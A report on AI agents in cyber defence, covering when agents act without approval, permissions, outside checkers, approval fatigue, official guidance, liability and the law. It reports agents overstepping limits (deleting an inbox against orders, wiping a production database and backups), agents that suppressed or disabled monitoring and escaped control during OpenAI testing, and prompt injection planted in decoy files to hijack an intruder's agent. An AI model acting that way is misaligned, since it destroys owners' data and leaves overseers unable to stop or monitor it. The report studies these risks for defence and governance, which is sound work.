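- *p* be the chance that the attack is real,
- *L* be the extra loss from waiting for approval if it is real, and
- *C* be the cost of acting if it isn't.

If the agent acts first, it causes a needless loss only when there is no attack, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *C*. If it asks first, the delay matters only when there is an attack, so the expected loss is *p* × *L*. Acting first is better when *p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which rearranges to

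*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

Suppose approval takes an hour, and in that hour the chance of a $5m breach rises by 12 percentage points. *L* is then $600,000. The agent should act without asking when the chance of an attack is above about 8% if acting wrongly costs $50,000, or above about 89% if it costs $5m.

The 8% threshold is lower than many managers would expect. At that level of confidence, about twelve in thirteen actions would be mistakes, and the retailer would still break even. A board that accepts false positives in only 1 or 2% of automatic actions, as Slankamenac suggested, is asking for a far more cautious agent. The board might have good reasons, such as keeping the staff's patience, but the agent would then pass up some actions that would save the retailer money on average.

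The rule assumes that the action is fully effective. If isolating a machine prevented only half of the extra loss, the thresholds would rise to 14% and 94%. The rule also assumes that the person who approves is always right, which the evidence on approval contradicts.

The agent's estimate of *p* also has to be accurate. Wrongly isolating the order server for four hours on an ordinary day costs $120,000, which puts the threshold for acting without asking at 17%. In the earlier example of staged alerts, the agent estimated *p* at 64% when it was really 15%, so it would act when it should have asked.

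The rule also fails, for a different reason, when the harm is irreversible. If a company might not survive the loss of its backups, nobody can put a sensible figure on *C*. Even setting *C* at $500m would raise the threshold to 99.9%. To check whether an agent that reports 99.9% confidence is right that often, the retailer would need thousands of similar cases, and it won't have them. This is another reason to prohibit outright any action that could cause such harm.

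### One mistake on many machines

The rule also fails when an agent applies it to each machine separately. Suppose wrongly isolating a laptop costs $500, and waiting costs $9,500 if the attack is real, so the threshold is 5%. If a routine software update triggers the same alert on 2,000 laptops and the agent thinks there is a 50% chance of an attack, it isolates all of them.

If the costs simply added up, this would still be the right decision, since a mistake would cost $1m and waiting could cost $19m. But a company that loses every laptop at once can't do much work, and its support staff can't easily reconnect 2,000 machines when their own are among them. If the mistake would cost $50m instead of $1m, the threshold for isolating all 2,000 is 72%, and the agent should have asked.

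An outage in July 2024 shows how far an error in security software can spread. CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs deep inside Windows, with the extensive privileges it needs to detect malware. On 19 July, a faulty update made Falcon look for a 21st piece of data where there were only 20, which crashed the machines running it. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million machines, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks around the world.

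A faulty CrowdStrike update, not an AI agent, caused the outage. The company distributed it through its normal release process and later found, in its own review, that a bug in an automatic checker had let the faulty file through. But a defending agent often acts through the same kind of software, so a bad command could reach just as many of its owner's machines. Withdrawing the update didn't repair the machines that had already crashed, and staff had to fix many of them by hand because they couldn't start up properly to receive a correction. CrowdStrike afterwards began releasing such updates in stages, so that a fault would show up on a few machines first.

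### Limits the model cannot change

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) has the fullest public list of limits that hold even when a model ignores its instructions. The agency wrote it with four allied agencies, and CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. Under the guidance, each agent has its own identity and cryptographic keys, and systems refuse any agent that isn't in a trusted register. If several agents shared an account, the owner couldn't revoke one agent's access without stopping the others, and the logs wouldn't show which agent had acted.

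That identity should carry only the permissions the agent's task requires. In May 2026, an agent at the software company PocketOS ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted an entire production database along with its backups. According to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*, the chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation. The joint guidance also recommends issuing credentials only when an agent needs them, and giving separate roles to agents that read data and agents that act on it, so that an agent reading hostile logs can't shut anything down by itself.

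Permissions can't distinguish a justified isolation from a foolish one, so the owner also needs a checker outside the model that reviews each request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one that reviews a coding agent's commands before they run. In one internal session, the agent tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of running programs), and the checker flagged the commands in time. This checker is itself an AI classifier, so it can make mistakes. In tests, it missed 7% of synthetic attacks designed to defeat it, even after Anthropic had improved it. Ordinary software is more predictable, but it can check only conditions that someone has written down.

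A rate limit deals with the problem of the 2,000 laptops. The retailer could let its agent isolate five laptops in ten minutes and require approval for the sixth. Real ransomware can spread to more than five machines in that time, so the agent should alert a person and send the evidence as soon as it reaches the limit. The limit also has to apply to all the retailer's agents combined, because ten agents with separate limits could isolate fifty laptops in the same ten minutes.

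Making actions expire limits how long a mistake lasts. If the order server's isolation ends after one hour unless somebody renews it, the cost of a mistake on an ordinary day falls from $120,000 to $30,000, and the threshold for acting falls from 17% to about 5%. But an intruder may wait for the isolation to end. Staff at the British Library lifted a block two days before the main attack, and a timer could lift one without anyone checking first. The software should therefore warn a person before the time runs out.

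Rollback means returning a system to its earlier state, which is possible only if someone recorded that state before the agent changed it. The owner also has to test that rollback works on a machine that is already disconnected from the network, because an agent that isolates a laptop by disabling its network connection may have blocked the only route for the command to reconnect it.

The joint guidance gives an example of why agents should have no write access to logs. An agent that installs updates has permission to write to any file. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes them. The agencies want a person to approve any request to delete logs. CISA's November alert recommends keeping logs on a separate, tamper-protected platform, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*.

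Finally, the owner needs a way to stop the agent even if it ignores every message, such as revoking its credentials. A stop can also be partial. Anthropic's coding agent goes back to asking for manual approval after the checker blocks it three times in a row or twenty times in a session. The retailer could similarly withdraw the agent's power to isolate machines but let it keep investigating, so that an attacker who triggers the stop doesn't also end the investigation.

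### PocketAgents

PocketAgents, which is unrelated to PocketOS, is a small working example of a checker made from ordinary software. Barbieri and colleagues treat the language model as untrusted and give it no direct control over the network. Each agent consists of three files. The manifest specifies which alerts start the agent, which actions it may request, what its report contains and how many searches it may run. The prompt explains how to investigate. The context file describes the network, including which machines are trusted and what traffic to expect.

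A response then goes through four steps:

1. A sensor raises an alert, and a program called the dispatcher starts the agent whose manifest covers it.
2. The agent searches the logs through a read-only connection, up to its limit.
3. It ends with a report in a fixed format that states whether it has confirmed an attack, and names the target.
4. The dispatcher checks that the report contains every required field in the right format, and that the manifest permits the action. Only then does it block the traffic.

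Barbieri and colleagues call the last step a typed boundary, because each field has to contain a particular type of data. A paragraph recommending that a suspicious machine be blocked has no effect, however convincing. An owner can also learn what an agent may do by reading its manifest, without predicting what the model will decide.

The 18 trials used two agents against the same simulated attack. One looked for infected machines contacting the attacker's control server, and the other for stolen data leaving the network. Each agent ran three times with each of three models.

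| Model | Attacks contained by the control-server agent | Attacks contained by the data-theft agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In the 13 successful trials, the attack infected only one machine and stole no files. In the other five, it infected seven machines and stole four files. The successful blocks came 26 to 76 seconds after the agent received its prompt, not counting the time needed to raise the alert. That is fast enough to matter even in an intrusion that lasts a few minutes.

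In one trial, the network's monitoring traffic and the attacker's traffic used the same outside address. The agent worked out which program and port the attacker was using and blocked only that connection. A fixed rule that blocked the whole address would have cut off the monitoring too.

Four of the five failures happened because the model's final answer contained no valid report. In one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku had written eight reports during its investigation but included none in its final answer, so the dispatcher did nothing. Accepting an earlier report might have stopped the attack, but it could also mean acting on a conclusion the model had since abandoned. A strict checker thus blocks some correct actions as well as wrong ones, so owners need a fallback for rejected reports, such as a fixed playbook or a call to a person.

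The trials can't show how often the agents would block harmless traffic, because every trial contained a real attack. All 13 blocks targeted the attacker's server. But the software checked only afterwards that the target had appeared in the logs the agent read, so nothing would have stopped a model from blocking a made-up address during the trials. The system's blocks also don't expire, and it can't require a second person to approve an action that affects shared equipment.

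Barbieri and colleagues planned 36 runs with six models, but half never reached the agent because the providers rejected the requests. Two of the model names no longer worked, and a third model didn't accept one of the settings. Similar failures could leave a company's defence agent without a working model during an intrusion.

### How much protection does approval give?

The usual safeguard for a risky action is to have the agent ask a person first. The protection depends on whether the person would notice a bad request, and there are two main reasons to doubt that they would. One is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The other is approval fatigue, in which people see so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

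Both have some experimental support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. Experience or training may reduce the problem. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) estimates that, on easy identification tasks, cadets at the US military academy at West Point followed wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the general public. However, the two groups differ in more than their training.

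Anthropic's study of its coding agent found evidence of fatigue among people answering permission requests. An outside firm recruited 1,053 paid testers and replaced one ordinary request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

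Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful. The study also didn't compare how many safe commands each side blocked, even though a checker that refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. But even if analysts did several times better than these testers, they would still approve many bad requests.

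If a person approves 86% of mistaken requests, asking first avoids only 14% of the cost of those mistakes. This lowers the threshold for the $5m shutdown from 89% to 53%. Taken at face value, the threshold rule then implies that the agent should shut down a production system without asking when the attack is only slightly more likely than not to be real. Improving the approval process would make more sense.

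Yan's experiment shows that reducing the number of requests isn't enough on its own. In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, a second relied on a model to review them, and a third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence.

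The group with rules saw 10.9 requests on average, compared with 18 for the group that reviewed every action, but it blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the overreaching actions. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. These were ordinary users with everyday tasks such as email and shopping, and 18 requests are probably too few to tire anyone. Still, a board that writes "ask a person" beside every difficult action is postponing its decisions, as most of Yan's participants did.

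When an agent does ask, the user also needs enough information to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request gave them too little information, for instance by showing a command without its effect on their files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that requests should show whether the user can recover from the action. In a useful request, the agent would tell the retailer's duty manager that isolating the order server closes the shop at a cost of $30,000 an hour, that staff can reverse it in five minutes, and which evidence points to an intruder.

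An agent that writes its own approval requests can make a bad action look harmless. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks designed to tire reviewers out or give them innocent-looking summaries. The retailer could have ordinary software fill in the cost and the affected services from its inventory, so the manager doesn't depend on the agent's description.

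There is little direct evidence from security teams. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes how researchers spent more than a year in a security operations centre building an AI assistant with its analysts. During the last four months, analysts reused the assistant's output in their closing reports in more than 90% of cases. That could mean either that the assistant was nearly always right or that the analysts had stopped checking.

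An owner can test whether its approvers refuse bad requests by occasionally planting one, as Anthropic did with its participants. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also proposes rotating people between tasks, having them regularly do the work without AI, and monitoring how their approval rates change as they tire. Some organisations also have legal duties of oversight, which a manager who approves every request would meet only formally.

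### What the official advice permits

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate issued its own guidance on using AI for cyber defence and contributed to joint guidance on all kinds of AI agents.

| | Australian guidance on cyber defence | Joint guidance on agents |
|---|---|---|
| Without approval | Narrow, preapproved and reversible actions | Low-risk and non-sensitive tasks |
| With approval | High-impact or state-changing actions | High-impact actions, such as system resets or deleting critical records |
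| When the agent is uncertain | It proposes a response for people to review | It stops and refers the matter to a person |

Neither of the two would let an agent shut down a production system by itself, but both could allow it to search logs. They are less clear about actions between these extremes, which include most containment measures.

The Australian Signals Directorate's advice seems to permit isolating a laptop with prior approval, because isolation is narrow and reversible. But isolation also changes the laptop's state, and the same advice calls for a person to approve state-changing actions. The agency probably doesn't mean this literally, since it also suggests using AI to run several response playbooks at once at machine speed, while keeping human oversight for high-impact decisions.

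The joint guidance appears stricter because it limits agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Few of a defending agent's actions meet both conditions, since it reads sensitive logs and can interrupt people's work. But the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also explain how to control riskier actions. Several agents must agree when the stakes are moderate, and a person must also approve when they are high. The agencies also advise introducing agents in stages, which suggests that the limit to low-risk tasks applies mainly at the start. Designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs approval.

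The advice to stop when uncertain fits defence least well. Stopping is safe for most agents because their work can wait, but an intruder can continue an attack while a defending agent is stopped. By the threshold rule, an agent that sees a 30% chance of an attack should isolate a machine if isolating it by mistake would cost $50,000 and waiting during a real attack could cost $600,000.

An owner can reconcile the two by approving the response to uncertainty in advance. If the retailer's policy is to isolate a laptop whenever the chance of an intruder is above 10%, an agent that estimates a 30% chance can't be sure the attack is real, but it has clear instructions. The action is still narrow, preapproved and reversible. For anything the policy doesn't cover, the agent should stop and ask.

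Both documents appeared before ARTEX, and neither measures the cost of waiting, which rises as attacks get faster. If that cost tripled to $1.8m, the threshold would fall from 8% to about 3% for the $50,000 action and from 89% to 74% for the $5m shutdown. To justify the shutdown, an agent would still need to be right about a production system roughly three times out of four, and no published test has shown an agent achieving that.

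## What does the law allow, and who answers for the agent's actions?

An owner can decide how sure its agent must be before isolating a server, but can't authorize the agent to break the law. What the agent may lawfully do depends mainly on whose computer it acts on.

### Inside the network and outside it

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and take information from it, or to intentionally damage one by sending it code or commands. Authorisation comes from whoever controls the computer. The online retailer from the earlier examples can therefore let its agent search, isolate or wipe the retailer's own machines, and turn away traffic at its own firewall. Other laws still apply. For example, privacy and employment rules may limit how much staff email the agent can read.

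The server an attacker works from usually belongs to a hosting company or another victim, and neither has agreed to let the retailer in. The act exempts lawfully authorised work by police and intelligence agencies, but it has no exception for self-defence. Many other countries have similar laws, so an agent that enters a rented server in the Netherlands may break Dutch law too.

Some countermeasures are harder to classify. A fake file on the retailer's own server does not access anyone else's computer, but a prompt injection in that file could lead an intruder's agent to hand over control of the machine it runs on. The retailer could argue that the intruder fetched the text uninvited, and a prosecutor could answer that the retailer wrote the text to get into that machine. No court appears to have ruled on this question.

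Members of Congress have tried to loosen the rule. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which Representative Tom Graves introduced in 2017 and again in 2019, would have given victims of persistent intrusions a defence against prosecution if they entered the attacker's computer to identify the attacker, disrupt the continuing attack or study the attacker's methods. They would first have had to tell an FBI-led task force what they were targeting and how they would avoid damaging other people's computers, then wait for the FBI to acknowledge the notice. Neither bill became law. Even if one had, the wait for the FBI would have prevented an agent from hacking back at machine speed.

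Japan reserves counterattacks for the state. A law passed in May 2025, which takes effect in stages through 2027, allows police and the Self-Defense Forces to enter and disable servers used in serious attacks. They normally need prior approval from an independent oversight body, and must consult the foreign minister if the server is abroad. Operators of critical infrastructure must report intrusions, but the law gives them no power to counterattack.

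### What followed the US strategy of March 2026

In a cyber strategy published on 6 March 2026, the White House promised to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" in ways that scale "network defense and disruption" (Just Security, *When AI Runs the Operations*). It also aimed to give private companies incentives to "identify and disrupt adversary networks" (TechRadar, *‘American Power will finally stand up in cyberspace’*).

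Federal advice on cyber defence has been more cautious than the strategy. The joint guidance that CISA announced in May favours starting agents on low-risk tasks, and CISA's November alert on attack frameworks contains no recommendation to deploy defensive agents.

On 12 August President Trump signed a memorandum directing the government to authorise vetted private companies to spy on foreign criminal hacking groups and disrupt their systems, as the law firm Cooley explains in *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026). Volz describes the main conditions in *Trump gives green light to US companies to aim hacks at cybercriminals*. A company must sign a contract with the government, risk losing $1m if it breaks the terms, and get written approval from officials before each attack. The programme excludes attacks likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount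 to a use of force under international law. It also excludes any group for which there is clear intelligence of ties to a foreign government.

The memorandum leaves US hacking law unchanged, according to KERA News' *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals* (2026). It gave the Justice and Homeland Security departments two months to settle the open questions. *New FBI cyber strategy seeks faster action against hackers, larger industry role* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the Justice Department was still working on the rules on 9 September. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross defended the programme later that month, according to Geller's *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics* (2026). The two months ended in mid-October, and there appears to be no public record of an approved operation.

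For the retailer, the memorandum changes very little. If its agent follows an intruder to a server abroad and breaks in, the retailer has no contract or written approval. A vetted security firm would have both, but waiting for approval would take away the speed that makes an agent attractive. The conditions Volz describes also don't distinguish between operations run by people and those run by AI agents.

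Participating companies would still face legal risks. The March strategy aimed to "address liability", according to Help Net Security's *No more soft play, President Trump warns in new cyber strategy* (2026), but former officials doubt that the memorandum does so. One of them, Jason Kikta, says it "pushes liability on to the companies", Lyngaas reports in *Trump allowing US companies to hack overseas groups under certain conditions*. Engadget's *US government to allow private companies to carry out cyberattacks* adds that the memorandum doesn't explain what happens if another country charges a company or its employees. Such charges are a realistic possibility, since the United States has itself charged foreign hackers.

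### When the agent blocks a supplier

A defending agent can harm outsiders without hacking anyone. In an invented example, the retailer uses a small parcel carrier whose booking system collects new orders from the retailer's network. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, a software update makes the carrier's system send far more requests than usual. The retailer's agent estimates a 30% chance of an intruder, blocks the carrier at the firewall and notifies the duty manager, who reads the message and lifts the block at 11 a.m. By then the carrier has lost $80,000, and a bookshop whose parcels travel in the same vans has lost sales.

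The retailer would answer to the carrier mainly under their contract. Such contracts often let one side suspend a connection if it reasonably suspects a security problem and gives notice. The retailer could defend the first hour of the block on that basis much more easily than the ninth.

The carrier could also sue for negligence, claiming that the retailer failed to take reasonable care. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, California law makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill" in managing their property. But courts in California and other common-law jurisdictions usually refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses unless the parties have a special relationship. The block damaged nothing that the carrier owned, so the carrier's best route to compensation is probably its contract with the retailer. The bookshop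 has no such contract and may recover nothing from the retailer.

Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, the retailer couldn't argue in its defence that the agent caused the harm autonomously. The rule applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The carrier still has to prove that the retailer is liable, and the retailer can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that the carrier should have announced its update.

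The agent's objective also leaves out the carrier's loss. Suppose a mistaken block costs the retailer $20,000 in late parcels, and waiting during a real attack would cost it $180,000. Under the threshold rule, the agent should act without asking if the chance of an attack is above 10%. Including the carrier's $80,000 loss raises the cost of a mistake to $100,000 and the threshold to about 36%, so at 30% the agent should have asked. A court deciding whether the block was reasonable could well consider the carrier's loss, even if the retailer never told its agent to consider it.

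**The vendor** that sold the agent would answer to the retailer, again mostly under a contract, but software contracts usually cap what the vendor pays. If the cap here is $50,000 and the retailer has to pay the carrier in full, the retailer is left with at least $30,000 of the carrier's loss as well as its own.

The clearest real test of such liability caps comes from the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024. Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike that October over losses it put at more than $500m, while CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract limited its liability to a few million. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta pursue claims that included gross negligence, which contractual caps often don't cover. The ruling did not decide who was right. The case also concerned a faulty update, which is easier to call careless than an agent's reasonable-looking mistake.

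**The model developer** is the party least directly connected to the loss. It normally has a contract with the vendor but not with the retailer or the carrier, and it did not choose the agent's tools or authority. A claim against it would be more plausible if it had hidden a known defect or misled customers about what the model could safely do.

Who ends up paying depends on what went wrong.

| What an investigation finds | Who would probably bear the carrier's loss |
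|---|---|
| The retailer never listed the carrier as an important supplier | The retailer |
| The vendor's software ignored a one-hour limit on blocks | The retailer, which could reclaim some of it from the vendor |
| A model update made the agent far too confident | The retailer, then perhaps the vendor; the developer only with evidence of a separate failing |
| An outsider staged the suspicious traffic | The retailer, if a careful company would have checked first |

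The retailer appears in every row because it connected the agent to its network and decided what the agent could block. It should therefore negotiate the vendor's cap and its own right to suspend suppliers before it switches the agent on.

### Whether insurance would pay

Cyber insurance typically covers the costs of a security breach, and some policies also cover system failures or a deliberate shutdown to limit an attack. These policies may not clearly cover the carrier's case, because nobody breached the retailer's network and the agent did what the retailer had configured it to do. A policy that covers shutdowns may require a particular officer to order them, so an owner should ask its insurer in writing whether an agent's decision counts.

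Insurers are also adding exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Lloyd's of London has required its cyber policies to exclude certain losses from state-backed attacks since 2023. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which Western governments blamed on Russia, caused the drug company Merck $1.4bn in losses. Merck's insurers tried to use an older exclusion for war, but a New Jersey appeals court ruled against them in 2023. Newer wording may favour insurers, so a dispute over who was behind an attack can decide whether the victim gets paid.

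### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against automation bias, override its output and stop it. The organisation using it must assign competent people to oversee it and keep the system's logs for at least six months. The act doesn't require a person to approve every action, so even a high-risk agent could contain an intrusion by itself as long as its overseers could intervene.

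Most defending agents probably won't count as high-risk. The category includes safety components used in managing critical infrastructure, such as water, electricity and major digital networks. The act's preamble gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example of a safety component, but states that components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not qualify.

The word "solely" leaves some doubt. An agent that only blocks hostile traffic at a water company fits the exemption, but one that also adjusts the pumps does not. The unclear case is an agent that disconnects a pump controller to stop an intruder, because it has a cybersecurity purpose and a physical effect. The exemption seems to depend on the purpose, so this agent would fall outside the oversight duties even though its mistakes could cut off the water supply. Courts might decide otherwise, because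 the preamble guides them but doesn't bind them as the act's articles do.

Other EU laws partly fill the gap. The NIS2 directive on cybersecurity requires the management of companies in sectors such as energy, water and health to approve and supervise security measures, and managers can be liable for failures. A new product liability directive treats software as a product if it reaches the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim for injury, damaged property or lost personal data without proving negligence, so a patient whose treatment failed because an agent disconnected hospital equipment might have a claim. It doesn't compensate businesses such as the parcel carrier.

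### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, alleging unfair business practices and public nuisance. In California, a public nuisance is a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It adds that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

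OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI developer has found, and that OpenAI has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations (*California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, IBTimes UK). The state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted only the 80 losses of control as violations, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them, so the demands for a court order and for OpenAI's profits matter more.

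The suit concerns a developer's tests, so it has little direct bearing on a retailer that buys a defending agent with its safeguards switched on, but its argument about foreseeability could still affect that retailer. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta said at a press conference that the ordinary duty not to build or test dangerous things without safeguards applies to AI as it does to cars and toys. Every published incident makes it harder for an owner to claim that nobody could have expected its agent to exceed its limits.

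An earlier suit bears more closely on hacking back. In September the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology asked a San Francisco court to stop OpenAI's technology from accessing other people's systems without authorisation. The suit relies on a state law against intentionally accessing computers without permission, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

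If the retailer orders its agent to enter an attacker's server, it clearly intends the access. But if the agent enters against instructions, it is uncertain whether anyone accessed the server "intentionally". The California rule against blaming the AI may not settle this, because it removes a defence without establishing the intent that a hacking law requires. An owner would be in a much weaker position if it knew that its agent had done this before and left it running.

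### The governance latency gap

*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, which Yazdinejad and colleagues published in July 2026 through Canada's Balsillie School of International Affairs, argues that problems like these share a cause, which it calls the "governance latency gap". The gap arises when a system can operate safely only by acting faster than people can judge, authorise or account for its actions. In their example, an electricity grid may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds, but approval procedures take minutes or longer.

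In their view, the gap undermines four assumptions behind current rules. All four can be applied to the blocked carrier.

| Assumption | What happened to the carrier |
|---|---|
| A person makes an accountable decision | The agent chose the block, within limits that people had set earlier |
| People escalate an incident by following a procedure | The block affected another company before anyone had warned it |
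| Oversight can rely on understanding a decision as it happens | Staff had to reconstruct the agent's reasons from its logs |
| Responsibility stays within one territory | If the carrier were in Canada, the block would have crossed a border just as fast |

Yazdinejad and colleagues propose four principles in response:

1. The operator sets an "autonomy envelope", which lists the actions the agent may take, the equipment it must never alter, how long its actions may last, and what it does if its sensors fail. A grid operator might let an agent isolate part of a network but not change the relays that protect the power lines.
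2. The agent asks a person, or continues with reduced authority, when any one of four measures crosses a limit: elapsed time, confidence, risk, or effects on outsiders.
3. Outside auditors can reconstruct each action from protected logs, including which versions of the model and the policy were in use.
4. Operators whose systems are connected agree in advance which automatic actions are acceptable, and notify one another when an action may affect a neighbour.

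The second principle would have helped the carrier, because the block affected an outside company. But it also brings back the delay it is meant to manage, since the duty manager didn't read the message for nine hours. Continuing with reduced authority is the better option here. The agent could have limited the carrier's requests to their normal rate, which would have kept orders moving and restricted what an intruder could do. The principle is also too strict in always referring deception to a person, since a decoy file inside the owner's network rarely harms anyone.

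The paper proposes a framework but does not test it. Its grid scenario is deliberately simplified, and the paper leaves operators and regulators to choose the limits. It suggests judging those limits by how often the agent escalates needlessly and how often it fails to escalate when it should. An owner could measure both on past incidents.

### Does accountability move to the design?

The paper's central claim is that accountability moves from the person who decides at the moment of action to the people who designed the system and set its limits. This partly fits the carrier's case. Nobody at the retailer decided to block the carrier, so an investigator would ask who gave the agent authority to block suppliers and why the carrier wasn't on a protected list.

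The shift is less new than Yazdinejad and colleagues suggest. Negligence law mostly doesn't require a person to be in control at the moment of action, though the frameworks they examine may assume one. Courts have long held companies responsible for harm caused by machines that nobody was operating, based on how the companies built, maintained and supervised them. Delta's claim against CrowdStrike likewise concerns how CrowdStrike tested and released its update, not a decision somebody made as the computers crashed.

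Accountability also extends to supervising the agent after the design is finished. The agent blocked the carrier in seconds, but the block lasted nine hours, and most of the loss occurred because no one was available to review it. California similarly accuses OpenAI of failures in supervision as well as design, alleging that it missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. An owner that documented a careful autonomy envelope and then ignored the agent's messages would still bear considerable responsibility.

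Holding "the design" accountable can also obscure who did what. The developer trained the model, the vendor built the software around it, and the retailer set its authority and priorities, so each could blame the others. The third principle helps because a log that records the model's version and the retailer's policy at the time can show whose choice led to the block. The agent must not be able to tamper with the log. According to the Associated Press, California's complaint notes that OpenAI found that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

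### Effects across borders

Defenders have blamed the wrong party before. In February 1998, intruders entered US military networks while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq, and officials suspected Iraq. Investigators traced the attacks to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli. In 2018, the malware that disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea contained false clues pointing to North Korea. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. People had time to correct both mistakes, but an agent that retaliated within seconds would not have that time.

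Blocks that didn't involve an AI agent have also reached far more people than intended, in one case despite a court's approval. In 2008 Pakistan's main telecoms company tried to block YouTube within the country, but networks elsewhere automatically copied its routing instructions, and much of the world lost access for about two hours. In 2014 Microsoft obtained a US court order to take over internet domains that criminals were using to control malware. The takeover also cut off large numbers of legitimate customers of No-IP, the company that owned the domains.

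The more alarming scenarios are still conjecture. Yazdinejad and colleagues suggest that isolating a substation in one country could disrupt a neighbour's grid, which the neighbour might see as hostile. Lyngaas reports that Chris Wysopal, a founder of the security firm Veracode, worries that a company hacking scammers in a foreign data centre might accidentally affect a hospital. Just Security considers whether a highly autonomous attacking agent could start a crisis by spreading into systems that control nuclear weapons, or by appearing to target them. There appears to be no public case in which a government treated a company's automated defence as an attack.

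Just Security also observes that decades of hacking between rival states have rarely led to serious escalation, partly because human operators could pause or abort an operation. Agents that act outside their owner's network would remove that control, so this record is less reassuring about them than about blocking and isolation, which people can usually reverse.

Under international law, a state is generally responsible for what a private company does on its instructions or under its direction or control. A foreign government could therefore hold the United States responsible for a mistaken attack under the August programme. The retailer's agent acts only for the retailer, so blocking a foreign carrier would normally lead to a commercial dispute. If the same agent broke into a foreign server, the government there might not know at first whether it was acting for a company or a state.
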